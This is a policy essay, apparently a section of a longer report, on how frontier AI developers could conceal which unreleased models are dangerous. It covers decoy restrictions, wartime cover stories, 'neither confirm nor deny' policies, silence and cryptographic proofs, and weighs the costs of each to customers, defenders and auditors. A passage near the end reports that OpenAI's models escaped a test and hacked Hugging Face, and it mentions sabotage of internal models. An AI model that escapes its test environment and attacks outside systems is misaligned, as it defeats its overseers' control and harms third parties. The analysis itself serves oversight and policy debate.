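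Despite these drawbacks, a fixed procedure makes it easier to hold developers and officials to account. An auditor can check whether a company ran every promised test and waited the full 14 days, even if the results stay secret. Without a rule, the auditor can only ask whether the company's judgement seemed reasonable. The law can also make a rule harder to ignore. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. But METR also found that all twelve companies' policies provide for updates, so auditors need to check both whether a company followed its rule and when it changed the rule, and be most suspicious of changes made just after a worrying test.

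Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous models under "a well-defined administrative process", to avoid arbitrary and secretive decisions. Lifland agrees that the government should have this power, but thinks contested judgements are unavoidable because the science of assessing AI risk is immature. Given that immaturity, a rule probably can't determine which models are safe, but it can specify who decides, by what date and on what evidence, and require a written reason for any exception. Officials who wanted to single out one company would then have to break a published procedure or explain themselves to someone with access to the record.

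## Restricting harmless models as decoys

A decoy restriction is a restriction placed on a harmless model so that restrictions reveal less about dangerous ones. Developers using decoys would need to hold back fewer harmless models than under a uniform procedure, which delays every model, but they would be holding back models they knew were harmless.

Suppose again that one model in five is dangerous and that developers restrict all of those. If they restrict no others, a restriction proves that a model is dangerous. To lower the probability that a restricted model is dangerous to 50 per cent, they must restrict one harmless model for each dangerous one, or 20 of the 80 harmless models in every 100. In general, if a share p of models is dangerous, then to keep observers' estimate of this probability at or below r, developers must restrict at least a share p(1 − r)/(r(1 − p)) of the harmless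 models.

| Chance that a restricted model is dangerous | Share of harmless models restricted | Needless restrictions per 100 models | Average leak per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0.72 bits |
| 80% | 6% | 5 | 0.54 bits |
| 50% | 25% | 20 | 0.32 bits |
| 30% | 58% | 47 | 0.13 bits |
| 20% | 100% | 80 | 0 bits |

The first few decoys hide the most information. However, decoys do not disguise the models that developers release normally. At the 50 per cent level, developers release 60 of every 100 models this way, and a rival can still be certain that all 60 are harmless. These releases account for more than half of the remaining 0.32 bits. Developers could hide that information only by releasing some dangerous models too, which would defeat the purpose of restricting them.

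As dangerous models become more common, developers have to restrict a larger share of harmless ones as decoys. If two models in five were dangerous, developers would have to restrict two-thirds of the harmless ones to keep the chance that a restricted model is dangerous at 50 per cent.

The arithmetic also depends on the rival knowing roughly how many restrictions are decoys. A rival that had never heard of decoys would treat all 40 restricted models as dangerous. Developers would therefore have to make known that some restrictions were decoys without revealing which.

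Using too few decoys can be worse than using none. Suppose 20 models in every 100 are dangerous, and a rival speeds up whenever it thinks a model is more than 50 per cent likely to be dangerous. Without decoys, the rival speeds up after each of the 20 dangerous models. If developers also restrict a quarter of the harmless models, it never speeds up. But if they restrict only a fifth of the harmless models, each restricted model has a 56 per cent chance of being dangerous, and the rival speeds up after every one of the 36, including 16 that are harmless. Decoys can also backfire if developers misjudge the rival. If it needed only 40 per cent certainty, restricting a quarter of the harmless models would lead it to speed up after all 40 restricted models, twice as many as without decoys.

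### Wartime deception and cover stories

The Allies hid their codebreaking in the Second World War by giving the enemy another explanation for its losses. Decrypted messages told the British when supply ships would leave for Rommel's army in North Africa. *The Influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (Hinsley, 1993), a talk by a historian who had worked at the Bletchley Park codebreaking centre, describes the standard procedure. Before attacking a ship, the British put an aircraft or submarine where it would spot the ship and send a sighting signal that the enemy could intercept. The crew did not know why they were there. The Germans and Italians concluded that Britain had 400 submarines in the Mediterranean and a huge reconnaissance force on Malta, when it had 25 submarines and three aircraft.

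Commanders also sent two or three other missions to search elsewhere, so that their own crews would not wonder why a single flight always found the ships. Those extra missions are the closest wartime match to decoy restrictions. They used up flying time but helped protect a very valuable secret. Hinsley (1992) said that the campaign against Rommel's shipping sank 45 per cent of the cargo sent in October 1942.

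The deception before D-Day was much larger. The Allies invented an army group in south-east England to make the Germans expect the main landing at the Pas de Calais instead of Normandy. According to MI5's *Agent GARBO*, the army group included 11 non-existent divisions, and a double agent with 27 imaginary sub-agents vouched for it. After the landings, the Germans kept 19 infantry and two armoured divisions at Calais through July and August.

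How much the deception achieved is disputed. According to HistoryNet, the historian Mary Kathryn Barbier argues that the Germans had expected an attack at Calais from the start, and that Allied bombing had damaged the French transport network too badly for the divisions there to reach Normandy quickly anyway. On this view, the deception at best reinforced an existing belief. A decoy restriction would probably also work best by suggesting something rivals already half believed. In 2026 they would readily believe that a new model was dangerous at hacking.

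The Germans believed the agent because some of his reports were true. Before the Allied landings in North Africa in 1942, he sent them accurate news of a convoy in a letter his British handlers timed to arrive too late to be useful. An AI developer would likewise need a record of honest warnings to make a decoy convincing.

Peacetime cover stories better show what happens when the audience includes the public. In the 1950s and 1960s, people reported high-flying American U-2 spy planes as unidentified flying objects. The Air Force blamed ice crystals and temperature inversions instead of acknowledging the flights or saying nothing, according to Deseret News' *Government lied to public about UFO sightings, CIA admits*. The historian Gerald Haines thought the deception was perhaps justified but "added fuel to the later conspiracy theories", The Independent reported.

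### When a feint works

In *Feints*, Hendricks and McAfee (2006) model an attacker that divides its forces between two places but wants only one of them. The defender cannot see the division but gets an imperfect report of which place faces the larger force. The attacker's best strategy depends on how accurate that report is. Suppose the attacker sends 70 per cent of its forces to one place, say Normandy. Hendricks and McAfee call the report "noisy" if it names Normandy less than 70 per cent of the time and "revealing" if it names Normandy more often than that.

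When reports are noisy, the attacker always makes a small feint and sends most of its forces to the real target. When reports are revealing, a small feint fails because the defender can tell where the larger force went. The attacker can't make a large feint every time either, since the defender would learn to guard the other place. So it has to be unpredictable, sometimes sending everything to the real target and sometimes putting more than half of its forces into the feint.

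The attacker gains most when the defender's reports are almost useless. If reports are almost perfectly accurate, the defender puts three-quarters of its forces wherever the report points, and the attacker gains only half as much. But once reports are already revealing, making them more revealing helps the attacker, because it can produce a false report with a smaller feint.

A public restriction is easy to see, so restricting a harmless model resembles a restriction that reveals a dangerous capability. Delaying a minor product by a week would probably fool nobody. The developer would have to choose a model that customers were waiting for and hold it back about as long as it holds back dangerous ones. Rivals would also have to be unable to predict when it would use a decoy.

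Restricting a harmless model as a decoy differs from a feint in one important respect. In a feint, each type of attacker wants to look like the other. If the Allies had been going to Calais, they would have wanted the Germans to expect Normandy. But apart from publicity, a developer usually has no reason to make a harmless model look dangerous. Hendricks and McAfee make the same distinction in business. The credit card company Capital One avoided conspicuous advertising so that Citibank would not notice its new products. This was not a feint, because a company with nothing new would have had no reason to pretend otherwise. Without an outside rule or a binding promise, developers would be tempted to sell their harmless models instead of restricting them as decoys.

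False statements cost less than delays, but they mostly fool less sophisticated people. In many of the cases that *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2003) examines, fully rational players exploit less sophisticated ones but are not deceived themselves. If that holds for AI, a false warning could mislead the hospitals and small firms that most need accurate warnings, but not a foreign intelligence service.

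### Racing against nothing

A country at war usually benefits when its enemy reacts to something imaginary. When a British-controlled double agent called TATE invented a danger to submarines south of Ireland, the German navy told its U-boats to keep out of the area. According to the NSA, this left some 3,600 square miles of sea where Allied ships were safe from U-boats.

A rival AI developer might also waste effort reacting to an imaginary capability, but it would react by buying computing power, hiring researchers and perhaps cutting back on safety tests. These steps would make it more capable whether or not the threat was real. It might even develop the ability that the decoy falsely suggested.

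The CIA's best-known cover story may have had a similar effect. In 1974 the agency tried to raise a sunken Soviet submarine with a ship called the Hughes Glomar Explorer. The billionaire Howard Hughes helped by posing as the owner of a deep-sea mining ship, according to the CIA's *The Exposing of Project AZORIAN*. To make the story convincing, the CIA paid for research into whether such mining could be profitable and held scientific meetings through intermediaries, according to Southern Fried Science's *The Glomar Explorer*. Soviet scientists attended some of these meetings.

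WWNO's *The Trojan Seahorse* (2025) credits the operation with accidentally starting a new industry. The historian Mats Ingulstad is more cautious. In Norwegian SciTech News' *Strange bedfellows*, he says companies such as the copper producer Kennecott had been looking into seabed mining for several years, so the CIA's story was about something that already looked increasingly feasible. The same doubt would apply to an AI decoy, because a rival might have pursued the capability anyway. But a cover story has to be plausible, which also makes it more likely that someone will invest in the idea.

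### The legal limit on governments

American officials could not openly run a decoy programme by classifying harmless information. Section 1.7(a) of the White House order on classification forbids them to classify information to prevent or delay its release when it does not need protection for national security. An official who classified test results that showed nothing dangerous about a model, just to confuse a rival, would appear to break that rule.

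Other rules also discourage improper classification. Officials with the authority to classify must have yearly training that covers avoiding over-classification, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *EO 13526* (2010), and they can face sanctions for classifying information improperly. Congress also passed a Reducing Over-Classification Act in 2010, as the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* notes. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemption 1* explains that an agency can use the Freedom of Information Act's exemption for secrets to withhold requested records only if they are "in fact properly classified".

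Publishing the results of harmless models could expose the dangerous ones by elimination. That is a reason to withhold the results of every model in the programme, and it resembles the case for classifying compilations of harmless facts. It doesn't justify picking out a few harmless models and pretending that they are dangerous.

The order also covers information, not access to products. It would not by itself stop an official from asking a company to delay a harmless model, although the official would need other legal authority to compel the delay. The order does not bind a private developer that uses decoys on its own initiative.

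### Customers, investors and defenders

Decoy restrictions would keep customers from using safe models. A uniform 30-day wait delays the 80 harmless models in every 100 by a combined 2,400 days. Twenty decoys lasting 120 days each would cause the same total delay. Decoys could not be much shorter than genuine restrictions, because rivals would learn to recognise them by their length. Twenty decoys would therefore delay harmless models less than a uniform 30-day wait only if genuine restrictions last less than about four months.

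A developer that sells shares could also face lawsuits if it called a harmless model dangerous and people traded on that claim. American securities law prohibits false or misleading statements about facts that matter to investors, and the reason for delaying a major product is likely to be such a fact. Giving no reason would be safer, but investors would ask for one, and a vague answer could be misleading if it implied a danger that did not exist.

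The most serious objection to decoys is that they mislead defenders as well as rivals. Suppose an emergency repair costs a hospital 6 units and a successful attack would cost it 10. If every restriction is genuine, and an attack is certain to succeed without the repair, the hospital should make the repair. If half the restrictions are decoys, its expected loss from doing nothing is only 5, so it should wait. A developer could tell defenders privately which restrictions were real, but anyone it told could leak the list. The Allies kept their codebreaking secret partly by strictly limiting who knew about it, but a developer can't do that if thousands of organisations need to repair their software.

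If the public learned that one restricted model was a decoy, people would also doubt the developer's earlier warnings. A company could explain having exaggerated a danger out of caution, but it could not expect anyone to believe its explanation for having invented one.

### The best case for decoys

Hespanha argues in *Application and Value of Deception* that deception can arise in mathematical games even when all the players are strictly rational. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2019) study a defender that can signal its ability to retaliate against cyberattacks but can't be sure who attacked it. The defender sometimes does better by sending noisy signals, which can deter an attack. Less intuitively, it can also gain by inducing the attacker to attack more.

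In computer security, a honeypot is a decoy machine that records what attackers do, so many attackers avoid anything that looks like one. *Planning Cost-Effective Deceptive Resource Denial* describes "fake honeypots", ordinary machines that defenders disguise as honeypots to scare attackers away. The paper also accounts for the harm to legitimate users who look suspicious by accident. That harm can be small because most users never try to break in, whereas restricting a harmless model as a decoy shuts out every ordinary customer.

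Decoys would be easiest to justify if a secret had to last only a few weeks, few people wanted the harmless model, and the developer made no false statements. Restricting an exploratory model that the company never planned to sell would not deprive customers of anything. But rivals would have little reason to think the company was withholding it because it was dangerous unless the company hinted at that, which would be deceptive.

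There is no public evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic restricted GPT-2, Claude Opus 4, Mythos Preview or Astra as a decoy. This is only weak evidence that developers don't use decoys, since a successful one would look like a genuine restriction. The closest case is Opus 4, to which Anthropic applied stricter safeguards as a precaution, but the company was open about its reason.

Such precautions can affect rivals in much the same way as decoys. Customers would still lose access to some safe models, and defenders would still have to act under uncertainty. But the developer would share that uncertainty, so it could publish its reason for each restriction without lying.

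## Disclosing nothing

A developer could also say nothing about any unreleased model. It would not announce the model, its test results or the restriction, and it would refuse to answer questions about them. Governments have used this kind of silence for decades, usually by saying they will "neither confirm nor deny" that something exists. They give this answer whether or not it does.

American lawyers call a refusal to confirm or deny that records exist a Glomar response, after the Hughes Glomar Explorer, a ship that the CIA disguised as a deep-sea mining vessel. Newspapers exposed the ship's secret mission in March 1975, then reported that the agency had tried to talk them out of publishing. The journalist Harriet Phillippi asked the CIA for its records of those attempts, and the agency replied that even the existence of such records was secret.

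In *Phillippi v. Central Intelligence Agency* (1976), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, compared refusing to say whether records exist to withholding a document that contained only a yes or a no. Judges can usually settle a dispute over secret records by reading them in private. Here there might be no records to read, so a judge would have to rely on the agency's sworn explanations. The court accepted that some of these might have to stay secret, but said the CIA must first explain itself in public as fully as it could, so that Phillippi's lawyers could challenge its reasons.

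By then the government had already retreated a little by disclosing in a Los Angeles tax case that it owned the ship. In 1977 the new Carter administration stopped refusing to say whether records existed, according to the D.C. Circuit's later ruling in *Phillippi v. CIA*.

The CIA had refused to confirm a story already published in a newspaper. The White House argued that an official admission could still damage foreign relations. An AI developer would gain less from refusing to confirm a leak, because a rival deciding whether to speed up its own work cares whether the story is true and may not need the developer to confirm it.

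### Why a truthful denial does harm

The formula fails if an organisation uses it only when the answer is yes. Suppose newspapers accuse ten people of being police informers, and two of them are.

1. The government denies the accusation for the eight who are not informers, because the denial is true and protects them.
2. It can't deny the other two accusations without lying, or confirm them without putting lives at risk, so it declines to comment.
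3. Anyone who compares the ten answers can identify both informers.

If the government declined to comment on all ten, each would have a 20 per cent chance of being an informer. A single denial raises that only to 22 per cent for the remaining nine, and four denials raise it to 33 per cent for the remaining six. But everyone else wrongly accused then has a good reason to demand a denial too, and each new denial casts more suspicion on those still waiting.

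After Freddie Scappaticci asked the government to deny that he had been its agent, Northern Ireland's chief justice reasoned in 2003 that once the government had cleared one person, refusing to comment on another would create "an immediate suspicion" that the second was an agent. Denying every accusation would not help, because people would stop believing the denials. The UK Supreme Court's *In the matter of an application by the Secretary of State* (2025) quotes his reasoning.

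British authorities have not always followed this logic. Deb, Murray and Tan (2025), in *Legacy Issues*, say that governments have applied the policy to the Northern Ireland conflict as a blanket rule but made exceptions, including for the informer Brian Nelson. The campaign group Police Spies Out of Lives (2016) describes similar inconsistency by the Metropolitan Police. The force helped the BBC make a programme about undercover work in 2002 and later confirmed that certain men had been undercover officers. In May 2012, in a case brought against it, the force began to neither confirm nor deny. If an organisation discloses favourable answers, observers can reasonably take its refusals as a bad sign.

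*To 'Neither Confirm Nor Deny'* (2018), a report by the British law reform charity JUSTICE, accepts that this reply can be legitimate, for instance during an ongoing undercover operation. A rule limited to such cases is easier to apply consistently than a general habit of secrecy.

AI developers have already made their future silence more revealing by explaining harmless restrictions. Anthropic gave harmless reasons for withholding Model 2 and for delaying its next model, so outsiders will notice if it declines to explain a later delay. To avoid this, it would have to leave harmless delays unexplained too, and put up with false rumours about them.

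### Ships that might carry nuclear weapons

The US armed forces have a stricter version of the policy. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear-Radiological Incident Public Affairs (PA) Guidance* (2015) requires officials to answer questions about where nuclear weapons are with a scripted sentence, "even when such location is thought to be known or obvious". A navy instruction quoted by Aftergood (2006) forbids personnel to pass on even rumours about the weapons aboard a particular ship.

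The department says the policy denies useful information to enemies, strengthens deterrence and protects the weapons from sabotage and terrorism. Kristensen's *In Warming US-NZ Relations, Outdated Nuclear Policy Remains Unnecessary Irritant* traces the policy to the 1950s, when the United States wanted to counter protests during port visits in Europe, and says the main aim was always to get its warships into foreign ports whatever the host's nuclear policy.

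This worked only if the host country stayed quiet too. In July 1984 New Zealand elected a Labour government that decided to ban nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships. The United States then asked to send the USS Buchanan, an old destroyer that could carry nuclear weapons but probably had none aboard. New Zealand's officials thought it "most unlikely" to be nuclear-armed, according to The Spinoff's *‘Turd in a punchbowl’*, but the deputy prime minister, Geoffrey Palmer, considered their advice too ambiguous to rely on. The government refused the visit on 4 February 1985.

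Within days, the United States cut its visible military and intelligence ties with New Zealand, according to NZHistory's *USS Buchanan refused entry to New Zealand*. It also withdrew its security guarantee. The next port call was not announced until July 2016 (Stars and Stripes, *US Navy to return to New Zealand after 30-year rift over nukes*, 2016).

New Zealand had asked for a ship that could not carry nuclear weapons. Kristensen thinks the Americans refused because they wanted to test whether New Zealand would accept ambiguity. Refusing was also consistent with the policy, because sending an obviously unarmed ship would have amounted to a denial, and other countries could have asked for the same. But punishing New Zealand did not deter other countries from challenging the policy. Port visits triggered an election in Denmark in 1988, and Sweden's governing party decided in 1990 to enforce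 its own ban.

The dispute was only partly about secrecy, because New Zealand also objected to the weapons themselves and the United States chose how harshly to respond. Still, it suggests what could happen if a country banned AI models with certain dangerous capabilities. The regulator could not accept "no comment" from a developer that wanted to sell a model there, so the developer would have to say whether its model had those capabilities or give up the market.

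A partial answer can also give information away later, if it has to be withdrawn. The United States removed tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines in 1992, and the standard reply now says that its general policy is not to deploy them there. But the navy plans to send nuclear cruise missiles back to sea, so Larsen and Wirtz (2025), in *Neither Confirm Nor Deny*, ask whether it should change the reply. If it drops the statement about general policy, observers may infer that the missiles have been deployed. A developer that tells the public that none of its unreleased models is dangerous would face the same problem once it had a dangerous one.

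### When someone has already answered

In January 2010 the American Civil Liberties Union asked the CIA for records about the use of drones to kill people. The agency refused to confirm or deny that it had any, because the answer would reveal whether it was at least interested in drone strikes. But in a public speech, its director, Leon Panetta, had already praised the precision of strikes in Pakistan. During the court case, President Obama and his counterterrorism adviser also discussed drone strikes in public.

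In *American Civil Liberties Union v. Central Intelligence Agency* (2013), the D.C. Circuit ruled that the CIA could not refuse to say whether it had records on drone strikes. The judges rejected that refusal as "a fiction of deniability that no reasonable person would regard as plausible". They did not order the CIA to release any records or find that it operated the drones.

The test is fairly strict. The person asking must point to specific public information that matches what the agency is protecting and comes from an official source. A disclosure by an unrelated agency does not count, though one by the president does. An agency can therefore keep refusing after a leak, but may lose the right to refuse if its own director discloses the information publicly.

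No court applies this test to AI companies, but rivals can use the same reasoning. If a chief executive hints at what an unreleased model can do, the press office hides very little by refusing to comment. Rivals also don't have to ignore unofficial sources. They learned about Mythos from the March 2026 leak, before Anthropic had acknowledged anything, and could judge the leaked documents on their merits.

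### A research group that stopped publishing

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on making advanced AI safe, decided in 2018 to stop publishing its research by default. According to its *2018 update our new research directions* (2018), most new results would stay inside the organisation unless staff decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

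MIRI worried mainly that nobody could tell in advance which theoretical ideas would help people build more powerful AI. An idea might resemble interval arithmetic, which keeps track of rounding errors but doesn't make computers faster, or probability theory, which doesn't explain how to recognise pictures of cats but was central to the discovery of machine learning. MIRI's researchers said they thought more freely at closed retreats, because they could have an idea first and decide later whether it was safe to share.

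Disclosing nothing avoids the problem of selective denials. MIRI withheld half-formed and useless results along with any dangerous ones, so outsiders could infer almost nothing from the absence of a particular paper. The research was a shallow secret from the start, since MIRI didn't hide that it was doing it.

MIRI expected the policy to make recruitment and fundraising harder and to deprive it of feedback from other researchers. It still expected to work significantly faster overall, but this was a forecast by the people who had chosen the policy. In December 2020, MIRI said that the research directions it had been pursuing had largely failed. Outsiders had seen too little of the work to judge whether secrecy had helped or hurt it.

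An AI company would find it harder to copy this policy. MIRI depended on donors willing to fund work they could not see, and it had no customers waiting for its next model.

### Whether a company could keep quiet

The first difficulty is that a secret is harder to keep when more people know it. Suppose each employee who knows about a secret model has a 0.1 per cent chance per month of letting it slip, independently of the others. With 500 employees, the chance of a leak is 39 per cent in the first month and 95 per cent within six months. With 50, it is 5 per cent in the first month and 26 per cent within six. Silence is therefore much more realistic for a test result that a small team has to protect for a few weeks than for a model that the whole company uses.

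Companies can also lose secrets through people who don't work for them. In July 2025 a staff member at the US government's Department of Government Efficiency accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal language models, according to AI Frontiers.

A developer can more easily disclose nothing about a model that customers have never heard of. It can also profit from a model it doesn't sell by using it to write code or do research, and AI Frontiers expects this incentive to grow. But if it withdraws a model that customers already use, or removes one of the model's abilities, someone will notice.

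A company that is raising money wants investors to know about its best work, but American securities law gives it some room to stay silent. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can't sue under the main anti-fraud rule over a pure omission, only over one that makes another statement misleading. The rules are stricter for the documents a company files when it offers shares to the public. A company that boasted about its safety record while hiding a dangerous model could also be liable, since the boast might be a misleading half-truth.

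#### What the law requires

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and protects whistleblowers (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). The law as passed also requires developers to publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it. For models used only in-house, the largest developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any catastrophic risk assessments. These summaries are exempt from public-records requests. A company can therefore keep an internal model secret from the public, but may have to tell the state about its risks.

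New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws covering transparency and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The European Union's code of practice, published in July 2025, also relies mainly on confidential reports. Signatories agree to give the EU's AI Office a safety report on each of their most capable models when they put it on the European market. They must publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

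These duties may soon become stricter. In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, told state agencies to draft recommendations on mandatory independent verification, auditors embedded in companies and wider incident reporting. Embedded auditors could learn about an unannounced model without the public finding out.

### Checking a model that nobody has heard of

The strongest objection to silence is that outsiders can't check something if they don't know it exists. Phillippi could take the CIA to court because she had read about the ship, but no outsider would think to ask for the test results of a model that only its developer knew about.

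An internal model can still harm people outside the company. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face in 2026, and that the company then asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed. AI Frontiers describes a slower danger, in which someone sabotages an internal model that helps to build later ones, and the damage could spread to its successors before any outsider has examined the sabotaged model.

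Employees might raise the alarm, but the law does not protect all of them. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who qualifies for protection.

The US military doesn't normally say whether nuclear weapons are present at a location, but after an accident on American territory, officials must do so if public safety requires it. AI developers could adopt a similar rule for a model that escapes or is stolen. This would help people respond to an emergency but would do little to prevent one.

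Confidential disclosure could help at an earlier stage. AI Frontiers calls on the US government to require more information about companies' most capable internal models, and suggests that the government's testing centre examine models earlier in their development. Reports should follow a fixed schedule and cover harmless models too, so that a meeting with officials isn't itself a sign of a problem.

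Recipients of the reports also need to be able to check and act on them. Moses points out that developers themselves write most of the disclosures that current laws require. Even an overseer who sees secret information may be able to do little with it. For example, a British coroner investigating the 1994 murder of Liam Paul Thompson in Belfast read secret files and decided to publish a short summary of them. The chief constable accepted this, but the Northern Ireland secretary objected, and in December 2025 the Supreme Court sided with the minister.

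Deb and colleagues, two of whom are on the board of the organisation that represented Thompson's family, argue that the ruling lets ministers block such disclosures as they see fit, even when the summary is extremely vague. Their concern also applies to AI. If an official could read a developer's reports but could not warn the public or order the developer to stop, confidential disclosure would provide little protection.

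### Proving a result without giving the method

A developer can offer outsiders proof that it has found something while keeping the method secret. Anthropic's hashes for the unrepaired flaws that Mythos Preview found are one example. Someone could guess the contents of a short or predictable document and check the guess against the hash, so the developer should add random text to such a document before hashing it.

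A published hash lets others check that a document hasn't been changed, but not that its contents are true. A developer could also publish hashes of ten different predictions and later release only the one that came true. Auditors could prevent this by requiring the developer to publish one hash per test and eventually release every document, at least to the auditors.

A zero-knowledge proof goes further, because it can show that a claim is true without revealing the secret behind it. Google used one in 2026 to support its estimate of the resources a quantum computer would need to attack widely used encryption. In this type of proof, the developer runs a public checking program on its secret design and publishes a short mathematical certificate that the design passed. Anyone can verify the certificate, but they can't use it to work out the design.

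A zero-knowledge proof is well suited to a claim such as "we have a circuit of this size that performs this calculation", but it is harder to apply to a frontier model. A developer could in principle prove that a particular model achieved a given score, but producing the proof takes far more computation than running the model. The proof also can't show that the test was a good one.

As Anthropic and Google used them, both methods disclosed that a discovery existed, and Google's also disclosed what the discovery could attack and how efficiently. A developer could hide even the existence of a discovery by publishing a hash every month, whether or not it had found anything. But outsiders would then learn nothing until the developer released the hashed documents, and even then they could not tell whether it had other models it had never mentioned.
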